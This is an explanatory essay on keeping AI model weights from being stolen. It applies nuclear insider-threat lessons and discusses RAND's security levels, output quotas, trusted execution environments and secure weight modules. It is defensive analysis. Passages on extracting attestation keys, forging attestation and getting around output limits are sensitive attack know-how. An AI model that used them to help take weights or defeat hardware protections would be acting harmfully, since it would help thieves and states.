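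Few of the cases behind this advice come from nuclear sites. *A Worst Practices Guide to Preventing Leaks, Attacks, Theft, and Sabotage* (Bunn and Sagan, 2018) also draws on casinos, drug companies and the US Army. Nidal Hasan, an Army psychiatrist, killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas in 2009. The FBI had seen his messages to an extremist preacher, and some colleagues were worried about him, but nobody put the information together in time. Bruce Ivins worked with anthrax at an Army laboratory. The FBI concluded that he posted the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001, but he died before any trial. He had a history of mental illness, yet he kept his access and could work alone in the laboratory at night.

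The two-person rule addresses that last problem by forbidding anyone to be alone with the material. Each person must be able to see what the other is doing and understand it well enough to notice if something is wrong. Bunn mentions that the guards of Russia's nuclear weapons use a three-person rule. Belgium extended both rules after someone sabotaged its Doel-4 reactor in 2014. NTI reports that investigators never identified the culprit, but found that two former employees with access to vital systems had left to fight for terrorist groups in Syria.

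The rule can reduce the risk substantially. In the earlier example, each person with access had a 0.1% chance a year of becoming a thief, so the chance of at least one thief among 100 people was 9.5%. The chance of at least two in the same year is only 0.46%, and those two would also have to be on duty together. Among 1,000 people, however, the chance of at least two is 26.4%. The rule therefore works best if the operator keeps the number of people small and decides who works with whom, so that two conspirators cannot arrange to share a shift. The calculation assumes that insiders act independently. A thief who recruits or deceives a colleague can defeat the rule much more easily than this calculation implies.

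The rule may work better for weights than for uranium. Software can refuse to copy a file until two people have approved, even when employees work in different cities. It can also apply the rule to senior managers, which would have been useful at Trenchant. The weak points are a colleague who approves every request without reading it and the administrator who maintains the approval software. The administrator's changes should also need a second approval.

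Continued monitoring is harder to transfer to an AI company. A nuclear worker usually accepts intrusive checks as a condition of the job, and the government can consult its intelligence files. An AI company recruits from many countries, competes for scarce staff and has no right to see such files. It could limit the strictest checks to the few people who can copy model weights, as nuclear sites reserve them for workers who handle Category I material.

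Operators in both fields also lack a good way to learn from each other's failures. Bunn and Sagan note that nuclear operators routinely share reports of safety incidents through international organisations, but have nothing comparable for security. Operators may fear that publicity will help attackers or embarrass the company. Each operator therefore learns mostly from its own mistakes, and insider thefts are too rare for that to work well.

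### Whether more guards make a site safer

American nuclear sites added guards quickly after September 2001. Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could make the sites less secure. A larger force gives terrorists more chances to place an accomplice who can help defeat all the other guards, which is another common-cause failure. Each guard may also make less effort because they expect someone else to respond, which Sagan calls social shirking and psychologists mostly call the bystander effect. Managers who feel well protected may overcompensate by taking on more dangerous work, which uses up the extra safety.

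To illustrate shirking, Sagan assumed that one guard is 75% effective and that each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn showed how much the result depends on this assumption. If each guard has effectiveness e and any one of n guards can stop the attack, the whole force has effectiveness 1 − (1 − e)^n. The table shows this effectiveness under Sagan's assumption and Bunn's three alternatives.

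| Guards | Subtract 15 points per added guard | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 | Grow, then decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 10% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% | 23% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% | 37% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% | 82% |
| 10 | 0% | 85% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 15 | 0% | 70% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

On Sagan's assumption, two guards are best and six are useless. If each new guard instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, the force peaks at about 92% with five guards and then slowly gets worse. With a factor of 0.95, the force quickly approaches 100% and stays there. In the last column, one guard alone at a big site achieves little, and each additional guard makes the others 20% more effective until there are ten. Each guard after the tenth lowers the others' effectiveness by 5%.

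Bunn found multiplication more plausible than subtraction, because many sites have large guard forces and the people who run them evidently do not think six guards are worthless. But neither he nor Sagan had public data to show which curve is right. Bunn also pointed out that effectiveness depends on the attack, since a force that reliably defeats three attackers may lose to ten. An operator should therefore ask how many guards it needs to defeat its design basis threat.

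Sagan and Bunn disagreed less than the table suggests. Sagan did not rule out adding guards, and Bunn gave more reasons why adding them in a hurry can go wrong. Existing guards may work exhausting hours, recruits may get less training and weaker background checks, and owners may hold down pay. Interviews with guards suggested that all of this was happening at some American power plants. But some guards also said they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they were so badly outgunned. Reinforcements might persuade them to stay and fight.

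*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) tests Sagan's three ideas in a computer simulation. In the earlier conference version, sites that need ten guards start with eight, and managers keep hiring as long as security seems too low. Without any of Sagan's problems, security rises to the target. When hiring outpaces the managers' ability to supervise guards, terrorists infiltrate the force and security rises briefly and then falls, which leads managers to hire even more guards. Shirking alone wastes money without reversing the benefit of hiring, but it makes infiltration worse. Overcompensation alone does not cause a collapse either, though it keeps the system close to one. If managers expand supervision along with the guard force, security reaches the target and stays there.

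The simulation shows that Sagan's argument is coherent, but it doesn't show how often real sites have the problem. Its results depend on assumed numbers, some of them extreme. In the simulation, one full-time infiltrator eventually makes the attackers eleven times as powerful. A force 20% larger than necessary loses 30% of its effectiveness per guard to shirking, which leaves it weaker than a force of the right size. The advice to expand supervision is sensible, but it partly follows from the assumption that supervision prevents infiltration.

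Sagan's first problem may be worse at an AI site than at a nuclear one. Bunn argued that one traitor among five guards could be disastrous in a gunfight against three attackers, whereas one among twenty would hardly matter. But a security engineer who can read the weights can steal them however many honest colleagues there are. An operator that hires 50 more engineers should therefore let most of them monitor the records of who uses the model but not read the weights.

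Overcompensation is a problem for AI sites much as it is for nuclear ones. A company that has built an expensive enclave may feel safe enough to put a more dangerous model in it, or to admit more users, and end up with as much risk as before.

### Testing with mock attacks

Operators can test the whole system by having a trained team attack it. The American exercises that Bunn describes use equipment like laser tag gear, so both sides can fight without anyone being shot. Before such a test, engineers can run computer models that use data from past fights between small military units to estimate who would win. These models mostly omit shirking and infiltration unless those problems affected the original fights.

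Mock attacks have found many weaknesses that operators then repaired, including the one at Los Alamos that thieves could exploit with a garden cart. But the guards know when the test will happen, so they are alert when they might not be on an ordinary night. This hides the kind of shirking that worried Sagan. Guards may also learn details of the attack beforehand. In January 2004 the Department of Energy's inspector general reported that two guards at Y-12 had seen computer simulations of the attacks shortly before an exercise in 2003.

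Exercises are also too rare to prove that a site is very secure. If guards win ten exercises in a row, their true success rate could still be as low as 74%, at 95% confidence. They would have to win 59 in a row to show a rate of at least 95%. American power plants have a major exercise about every three years, so this would take one plant about 177 years. A failed exercise is therefore much more informative than a successful one. Exercises also last only a few days, so they cannot reproduce an insider who waits for years.

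AI operators have an advantage over nuclear sites in testing their security, because a hired team can attack a computer network every week, without warning, using the same methods as a real thief. The team can try to steal a decoy file the same size as the dangerous model, so that the test doesn't create another copy of it. Testers can also phone employees and ask for passwords or, with management's approval, offer them bribes.

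The main limit of these tests is the testers' skill. A commercial team does not have the secret tools of a foreign intelligence service, so even a long series of successful defenses is weak evidence that a site could stop the strongest attackers. The government would have to supply its own team to test a site against a state attacker.

Outside inspectors can look for weaknesses between exercises. The IAEA has sent more than 100 teams to review countries' nuclear security since 1996, but it sends them only when a government asks. NTI found that only a third of countries with nuclear material or facilities had asked for such a review in the past five years. Countries that know their security is poor may be the least likely to invite inspectors, and AI developers could be reluctant for the same reason if reviews remain voluntary.

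## What cybersecurity recommends for holding model weights

Most nuclear security methods protect a building, but model weights can also leak through a network. RAND's 2024 report gives the most detailed public advice on preventing this. It draws on published work and on interviews with 32 people, including government officials, security staff at leading AI companies and two specialists in insider threats.

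### The five security levels

RAND defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the class of attacker a system can probably stop. The lowest class consists of amateurs and hackers who attack at random, and the second of professionals who make a moderate effort. The third includes criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees. The fourth covers the standard operations of leading state-backed groups, which can mount more than 100 of them a year. The fifth covers the few operations that the most capable states give top priority.

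Experts then estimated each class of attacker's chance of success in a single operation against an ordinary technology company, for each of the 38 attack vectors. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20%, and a score of 5 means more than 80%. Bribery scored 1 for the two lowest classes, 4 for the next two and 5 for the top one. A countermeasure generally went into the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1.

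This cut-off is lenient to the defender. An attack with a 15% chance of success counts as infeasible, yet five independent attempts would have a 56% chance of succeeding at least once. Getting an accomplice hired scored 1 for criminals and 3 for ordinary state operations, so based on the scores alone, defences against it would not be required until SL4. But the experts adjusted the results afterwards, and SL3 requires background checks for all employees.

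The table gives the main requirements of the upper three levels. Each level also includes everything below it.

| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers to stop | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Most standard operations by capable states | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states |
| Where the weights are | A few centrally managed locations | Physically separate systems with a few controlled connections | A completely isolated network, or special tamper-resistant devices |
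| Data that may leave | Limits on researchers who run their own code | About 5% of the weights' size a year, enforced by hardware | At most 50 GB a month from the isolated network, after review by several people |
| Independent layers of defence | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Physical security | Two locked doors or checkpoints on every route in | Guards and digital systems, no phones or laptops nearby | Armed guards, and nobody works alone |

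RAND offers these as benchmarks for comparison, not as a standard that an auditor could certify. At least one detail needs correcting before anyone uses them as a specification. The SL5 devices are supposed to meet "Security Level 6" of FIPS 140-3, but this US standard for cryptographic equipment has only four levels.

The levels also cover only the theft, copying or imitation of weights, so a company could reach SL4 and still have an incident like the unauthorised use of Mythos Preview, in which nobody took the weights.

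### Rules that build on the levels

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, contains similar security terms for the most capable models. Signing is voluntary and gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A developer that signs has to state which attackers its security should stop, including at least insiders and non-state outsiders. It keeps a register of every device and location that holds unreleased weights, encrypts those weights, and limits who can access them. It should also use trusted execution environments where feasible.

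These terms cover roughly the same attackers as SL3. They require protection against states only if the developer expects states to attack, which gives a developer some room to choose an easier security target. A model is exempt if anyone can download a more capable one, which makes sense because its abilities are no longer scarce.

Google DeepMind's safety framework uses the same security levels and recommends, for example, SL4 for a model that could fully automate AI research. The industry task force that Thiergart co-leads is drafting recommendations for data centres that would meet SL5.

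Writing security requirements has been easier than testing whether companies meet them. *AI Security Priorities* notes that organisations and regulators still lack practical ways to test compliance. It recommends studying whether different assessors reach the same result and whether companies that score well have fewer incidents.

### Fewer copies and fewer people

To protect its model weights, a developer has to keep track of every copy. At SL2, the weights are stored only on servers, never on laptops, and the security team either prevents stray copies or searches for them regularly. At SL3, researchers can no longer make extra copies themselves, and each new copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive. These rules remove extra, less secure copies as a leak vector, and RAND considers them a prerequisite for many other controls.

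This is an argument for few sites, but not necessarily for one. Even at SL4, a developer may have several protected systems, each of which can be anything from one server to a whole data centre. They all need to meet the same high standard, and one body needs to know where they all are.

The SL3 benchmark also limits how many people have access to the weights. At most 20 people can have the ability to copy them, 50 can work with them freely on an isolated network, and 100 can run their own code on them with limited output. At the 0.1% yearly risk per person assumed earlier, 20 people give a combined risk of 2.0%, compared with 63.2% for 1,000. Limiting access also gives outsiders fewer employees to bribe or impersonate.

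Some experts told RAND that weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought such a reduction unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. Part of this disagreement disappears if most researchers get access that doesn't let them copy the weights.

### Narrow interfaces and slow connections

Customers only need to send and receive text. Researchers who train a model further can often manage with one function that returns the model's results and another that sends corrections back through it. The security team has to check such functions carefully, because even a function that returns only one weight per call lets a program copy the whole model by calling it enough times.

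This measure would hinder research, including some work on making models safer. According to RAND, many existing tools for debugging and for interpretability research (the study of how a model works inside) need full access to the weights and would break the SL3 rules. Researchers could still work freely in an isolated room that no electronic device may enter or leave, but such rooms are expensive and hard to provide for hundreds of people.

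A limit on outgoing data allows researchers more freedom. If a researcher may run any code on a one-terabyte model but can take out only 1 GB of results a month, the quota in one of RAND's examples, copying the whole model would take 83 years. But a thief may need much less than the whole model. If the developer stores each weight in 16 bits, a version with 4 bits per weight takes up 250 GB and still works fairly well. In models that use different parts for different questions, a quarter of the compressed weights (62.5 GB) might be enough to be dangerous.

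| What the thief takes | One account at 1 GB a month | Fifty accounts at 1 GB a month each | SL4 limit of 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full terabyte | 83 years | 20 months | 20 years |
| A 4-bit version | 21 years | 5 months | 5 years |
| A quarter of the 4-bit version | 5 years | 5 to 6 weeks | 15 months |

The same example suggests fifty accounts. The quota is a strong defence against one dishonest researcher, but a flaw in the system that enforces it could give a thief all fifty accounts at once. A limit on everyone's combined output avoids this problem. RAND also suggests a combined limit below 1% of the weights' size a year, but all the researchers would then have to share less than 10 GB a year.

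Such limits are harder for popular services to meet. In the earlier example, a two-terabyte model sent out 400 GB of answers a day. The SL4 limit allows each protected system only 100 GB a year, so the operator would have to split the traffic among about 1,460 servers, each with its own limit. A large company may well have that many, but a thief who could collect data from all of them would need only five days to take out all two terabytes.

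RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about output limits. Some considered them extremely useful and nearly harmless to legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Each view is reasonable for some sites. A laboratory with fifty users can work within a tight limit that would be impractical for a public chatbot, which is another advantage of giving a dangerous model to only a few users. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun to restrict outgoing bandwidth from the systems that hold its weights, though it called these controls preliminary.

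### Layers of defence

A capable attacker will probably know some flaws that the defenders do not. The upper levels therefore require independent layers of defense, each of which should hold even if the attacker has completely defeated the others. Testers attack each layer separately, and the system fails the test if any layer fails.

Suppose each security layer has a 10% chance of failing against a given attacker. If the layers are independent, two fail together 1% of the time, four 0.01% of the time, and eight once in 100 million attempts. Now add a 1% chance of a common-cause failure, such as a supplier's backdoor that opens every layer. The chance of a theft becomes about 2% with two layers and about 1% with either four or eight. In this example, an operator that already has four layers should look for shared suppliers and administrators before it builds a fifth.

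### Outside attack testing

At SL3, an outside team of very skilled testers receives the system's design, its code and an employee's login so that they can find out what an insider could do. A team that starts from the internet may spend all its time on the first layer of security and never test the others. At SL4, a program inside the protected system also continually tries to contact the outside world, so the operator finds out if someone has opened a connection by mistake.

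*AI Security Priorities* proposes giving testers whatever a state attacker might already have, including passwords and the network access that an unknown software flaw would provide. It also suggests deadlines, such as two weeks to repair an urgent weakness and four weeks for a less urgent one, followed by a new test. Without deadlines, a company can pay for an excellent test and then leave the weaknesses unrepaired.

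### Vendor accounts

At SL3, no outside service has access to the weights, and any supplier that could access other sensitive material must be about as secure as the developer. Everyone with access must renew it regularly. The contractor's login that gave access to Mythos Preview shows why these rules matter for the use of models as well as for their weights.

These rules are hard to follow for developers that rent data centres. At SL3, a copy of the weights in a rented data centre should be on machines that no other customer uses, in a part of the provider's network reserved for sensitive data. RAND suspects that standard cloud services can't meet SL4, since the developer's hardware would need at least a room of its own. A developer that moves to SL4 might therefore have to leave many of its rented sites, even if it sees no other reason to consolidate.

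### Trusted execution environments

Encryption protects weights on a drive or on their way to another building. To answer a question, though, a chip has to decrypt them, and anyone who controls the machine at that moment may be able to copy them. A trusted execution environment is meant to close this gap. In outline, it works like this:

1. The developer encrypts the weights, keeps the key, and sends only the encrypted file to the data centre.
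2. A processor there sets up a protected area, loads the software that will run the model, and calculates a digital fingerprint of that software.
3. The processor signs the fingerprint with a secret key that comes with the chip. This step, called attestation, should prove that approved software is running on a genuine, protected processor.
4. The developer's key server checks the signature and the fingerprint. If both are correct, it sends the decryption key over an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected area.
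5. The software decrypts the weights and runs the model. The processor encrypts whatever it writes to separate memory chips, so other programs and the data centre's administrators see only scrambled data.

This technology closes two leak vectors, theft by a dishonest cloud administrator and theft by a hacker who has taken over the machine's operating system. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was the right next step for protecting weights, although it was not ready for large-scale use in mid-2024. By early 2026, according to *AI Security Priorities*, Microsoft was working with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic, to bring it into everyday use.

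The environment runs whatever software the developer approved. If that software can output the weights, encrypting the memory doesn't protect them, so RAND recommends running only audited code that returns nothing but the model's answers. RAND also recommends that the decryption key be created inside the environment and never leave it, which is stricter than the usual procedure. The design doesn't prevent distillation, because users still receive the model's answers.

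Secrecy also makes the defenders' work harder, because operators need a way to investigate a break-in when they can't look inside the protected area. *AI Security Priorities* lists several practical problems that slow adoption, including the lack of a common attestation format for different manufacturers' chips.

This would let an operator with many sites run a model on someone else's hardware with less risk from each rented data centre. But all those sites would then depend on the same few chip makers, which would create a new source of common-cause failure.

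### Physical attacks on protected chips

RAND warned in 2024 that the AI-chip versions of this technology did not protect against physical attacks. In autumn 2025, academic researchers demonstrated three such attacks on the ordinary processors that work alongside those chips.

A team including researchers from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built a device called Battering RAM for about $50. It sits between a processor and its memory and quietly redirects data, defeating protections from both Intel and AMD. In WireTap, a group from Georgia Tech and Purdue University used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract an attestation key from an Intel processor. Both attacks worked on DDR4, an older type of memory. Later in October, a third attack, TEE.fail, targeted the newer DDR5 memory. It recovered attestation keys from Intel's current systems. On AMD's, it recovered signing keys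 from software running inside the protected area, but not the attestation keys. It also undermined the protection of Nvidia's AI chips, which relies partly on the processors beside them.

WireTap and TEE.fail exploit a weakness in the memory encryption. If a processor writes the same data to the same place twice, the encrypted result is the same both times, so an observer can recognise repetitions without being able to read the data. The researchers worked out an Intel processor's secret attestation key by watching its memory while it signed messages.

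With that key, an attacker can forge the attestation in the third step above. He may not have to enter the developer's building, because he could buy a server, extract its key at home, and use that key to pose as a genuine protected machine. If the developer's key server releases decryption keys to any machine with a valid attestation, an attacker who can reach the key server and the encrypted weights gets the model. A careful developer would therefore release keys only to listed machines in data centres that it has inspected.

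Intel and AMD consider attacks of this kind outside the scope of their products' protections. That is defensible for customers who worry about remote hackers, but an AI developer also has to consider that a technician in a rented data centre could take a bribe to attach a small circuit board. Trusted execution environments are therefore useful alongside guards and locks, but their protection is a poor reason to put weights in many lightly guarded buildings.

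### A device built only to hold weights

A more ambitious proposal is the secure weight module, a single-purpose device that stores a model, runs it and has no function for releasing the weights. Banks and internet companies already protect their most important cryptographic keys with a similar device, the hardware security module, which can sign a message with a key without revealing it. RAND proposed extending the idea to AI as one way of meeting SL5.

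*AI Security Priorities* describes a possible design for a hardware module that holds model weights. An ordinary AI chip depends on an operating system, drivers and other software, and a flaw in any of them may expose the weights. The module would replace all this with fixed circuits that can only run a model. The operator would write the weights once into a separate part of the memory, with no path from there to the output. A second circuit would check that the chip performs only permitted operations. The case would detect drilling or other tampering and erase the secrets inside. Because the module would be much simpler than a general-purpose chip, engineers might be able to prove mathematically that parts of it are secure.

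The proposal is far from finished. A hardware security module performs small calculations on small keys, whereas a secure weight module would have to contain something like a full AI accelerator and still run quickly. The paper suggests a target of less than 10% loss of speed. It cites estimates of 18 months to four years for developing casings that resist state attackers, and gives an estimate of several years for the whole module. Someone also has to decide who holds the keys and how to repair the device's own software without creating a way in for attackers.

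Even a perfect module would leak some information about the model through its answers. A thief can train another model on them, which is called distillation, or try to reconstruct some of the weights mathematically. The module could return less detail, hide the model's intermediate reasoning or add a little random noise, but each measure makes the model less useful to honest customers. The paper calls this an open problem, and solving the equivalent problem for hardware security modules took decades of cryptographic research.

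If secure weight modules worked, the number of places holding a model would matter less, because a thief who broke into a building would no longer get the weights. But every module would presumably share one design, so a flaw in the circuits would affect all of them. The manufacturer might have to replace the modules to fix it, so the operator would still want to know where each one was.

### Knowledge that leaves with people

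Securing devices and buildings does not protect what researchers remember. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same method to the techniques and design knowledge that improve AI systems. It lists 44 attack vectors and defines five security levels for this knowledge, parallel to those for weights.

Such techniques are valuable. If better algorithms keep halving the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months, a rival who steals a year's progress could train an equally good model with roughly a third of the computing power. Stealing a useful idea doesn't require a fast connection, because a thief can overhear it in a conversation or read it on somebody's screen.

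The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated human and organisational routes as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. Many of these leaks don't require a dishonest employee, since a researcher may reveal too much in a conference talk or while chatting with friends at another company.

The main defence is to divide the knowledge so that few people know all of it. If 200 researchers each have a 0.1% chance a year of passing on what they know, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is 18.1%. If every researcher knows everything, that person can give away everything. If the developer divides the researchers into ten groups that don't share their methods, the chance of a leak is still 18.1%, but one leaker can give away only about a tenth of the knowledge. This is like the earlier case where each site holds one part, with groups of people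 in place of sites.

Keeping groups from seeing each other's work also directly hinders research, because someone in one group can no longer notice that another group's idea solves her problem. The two lowest security levels mostly require good ordinary practice, and the third adds measures such as an insider-threat programme and a formal classification of secrets. The top two could require shielded facilities, government-style vetting, and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security to conflict with productivity more for secrets than for weights, because the restrictions affect people's daily work rather than one large file.

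A developer may reasonably protect its weights and its techniques at different security levels. If it thinks attackers mainly want the weights, it could keep them at the fourth level and the techniques at the second. Protecting the techniques more strongly than the weights makes less sense, because stolen weights can reveal some of the techniques that produced them.

### What experts would do first

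*AI Security Priorities*, published in July 2026, was an attempt to rank the remaining work. Its researchers invited 30 people to preliminary interviews, held five, and drew up about 60 possible projects. At a workshop, 14 experts from industry, government and civil society added more and scored each project's importance from 1 to 5. Seven other experts then estimated how much effort each project would take.

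A national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI ranked first for importance, followed by better sharing of information about threats and incidents, rules for what AI agents may do, and trusted execution environments. The secure weight module ranked eighth. The cost-effectiveness ranking was quite different, with a public collection of security advice first and specifications for top-level attack testing second.

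The exact order means little. The researchers converted the scores of 1 to 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 before averaging them, so if one of the 14 experts changed a 4 to a 5, a project's average would rise by more than six points. The deterrence strategy averaged 46.9 and the secure weight module 35.5. With so few experts and such varied scores, the standard error of each average is around 12 points, so the averages don't reliably separate first place from eighth.

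Cost-effectiveness has a problem of its own. The formula is

Cost-effectiveness = importance / (effort × (existing projects + 1))

Suppose a project has an importance of 40 and an effort score of 4. It scores 10 if nobody else is working on it and 1 if nine groups already are. This helps someone looking for a neglected project to start, but it is a bad guide for the operator of a site, who needs working protection however many other groups are developing it. The public collection of advice ranked first with a score of 2.29, despite an importance of only 8.75, while the secure weight module scored 0.03.

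Some of the people behind the ranking could profit from it. Three work for Irregular, which sells attack testing and security assessments to AI developers and governments, and two of them are founders with shares in the company. Irregular's researchers also helped to design the interviews and the workshop. Another contributor co-founded a company that sells tools for monitoring AI agents. *AI Security Priorities* declares all this, and the independent reviewers received the declaration before they began. The disclosure reduces the conflict of interest but doesn't remove it, particularly for the high rank of attack testing. However, the published top ten leaves out methods for assessing AI companies, which would also bring Irregular business, even though they come second for cost-effectiveness in the detailed scores.

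Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote the 2024 report on weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a page on the company's website. Sella Nevo of RAND helped write that report, as well as the report on algorithmic insights and the list of priorities. Agreement among these three documents is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three separate teams would be.

### Whether SL5 is attainable

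In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community. Some of its experts believed that the SL3 measures would already be enough against every attacker, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by the most capable states. They agreed more about which measures belonged on the list than about which ones would reduce the risk most. Nobody has measured how much the risk of theft falls from one level to the next.

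How best to hold the weights may depend on what the model is for. If a few people use a model on the premises, its operator could keep it on a completely isolated network, using methods that governments already apply to top-secret information. A model that answers the public over the internet can't be isolated this way, so for that case the SL5 benchmark relies on secure weight modules, which in 2026 were still a proposal. A single site with no outside connection could therefore come much closer to SL5 than any commercial service.

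Either way, the work gets slower. At SL4, changes to the software that handles the weights wait at least 24 hours so that several people can examine them. The security team can veto products. Popular machine-learning software would probably fail the required review, so the developer would have to secure it or write its own. At SL5, staff may not break a security rule even to restart a failed service, and if they lose a key, they permanently lose the data it protects. A company in close competition will find these rules hard to accept unless its rivals must follow them too.

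Developers claim much less than SL5. When Anthropic introduced stronger protection for its weights in May 2025, it reported more than 100 security controls, including a requirement that two people approve certain actions. It meant these to stop criminals, corporate spies and most insiders, but not the most sophisticated insiders or states that single out the company. This is close to SL3, and fits the unverified assessments from late 2026 that put both Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below that level. OpenAI says it has many layers of protection but doesn't say which attackers they should stop, so its claim is harder to place on the scale.

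Reaching higher security levels could take years, because some measures involve rebuilding data centres and replacing suppliers. RAND generally advises companies to finish one level before paying for the next. A company that must move up several levels quickly should instead start the slowest measures immediately, while still completing the easier ones.
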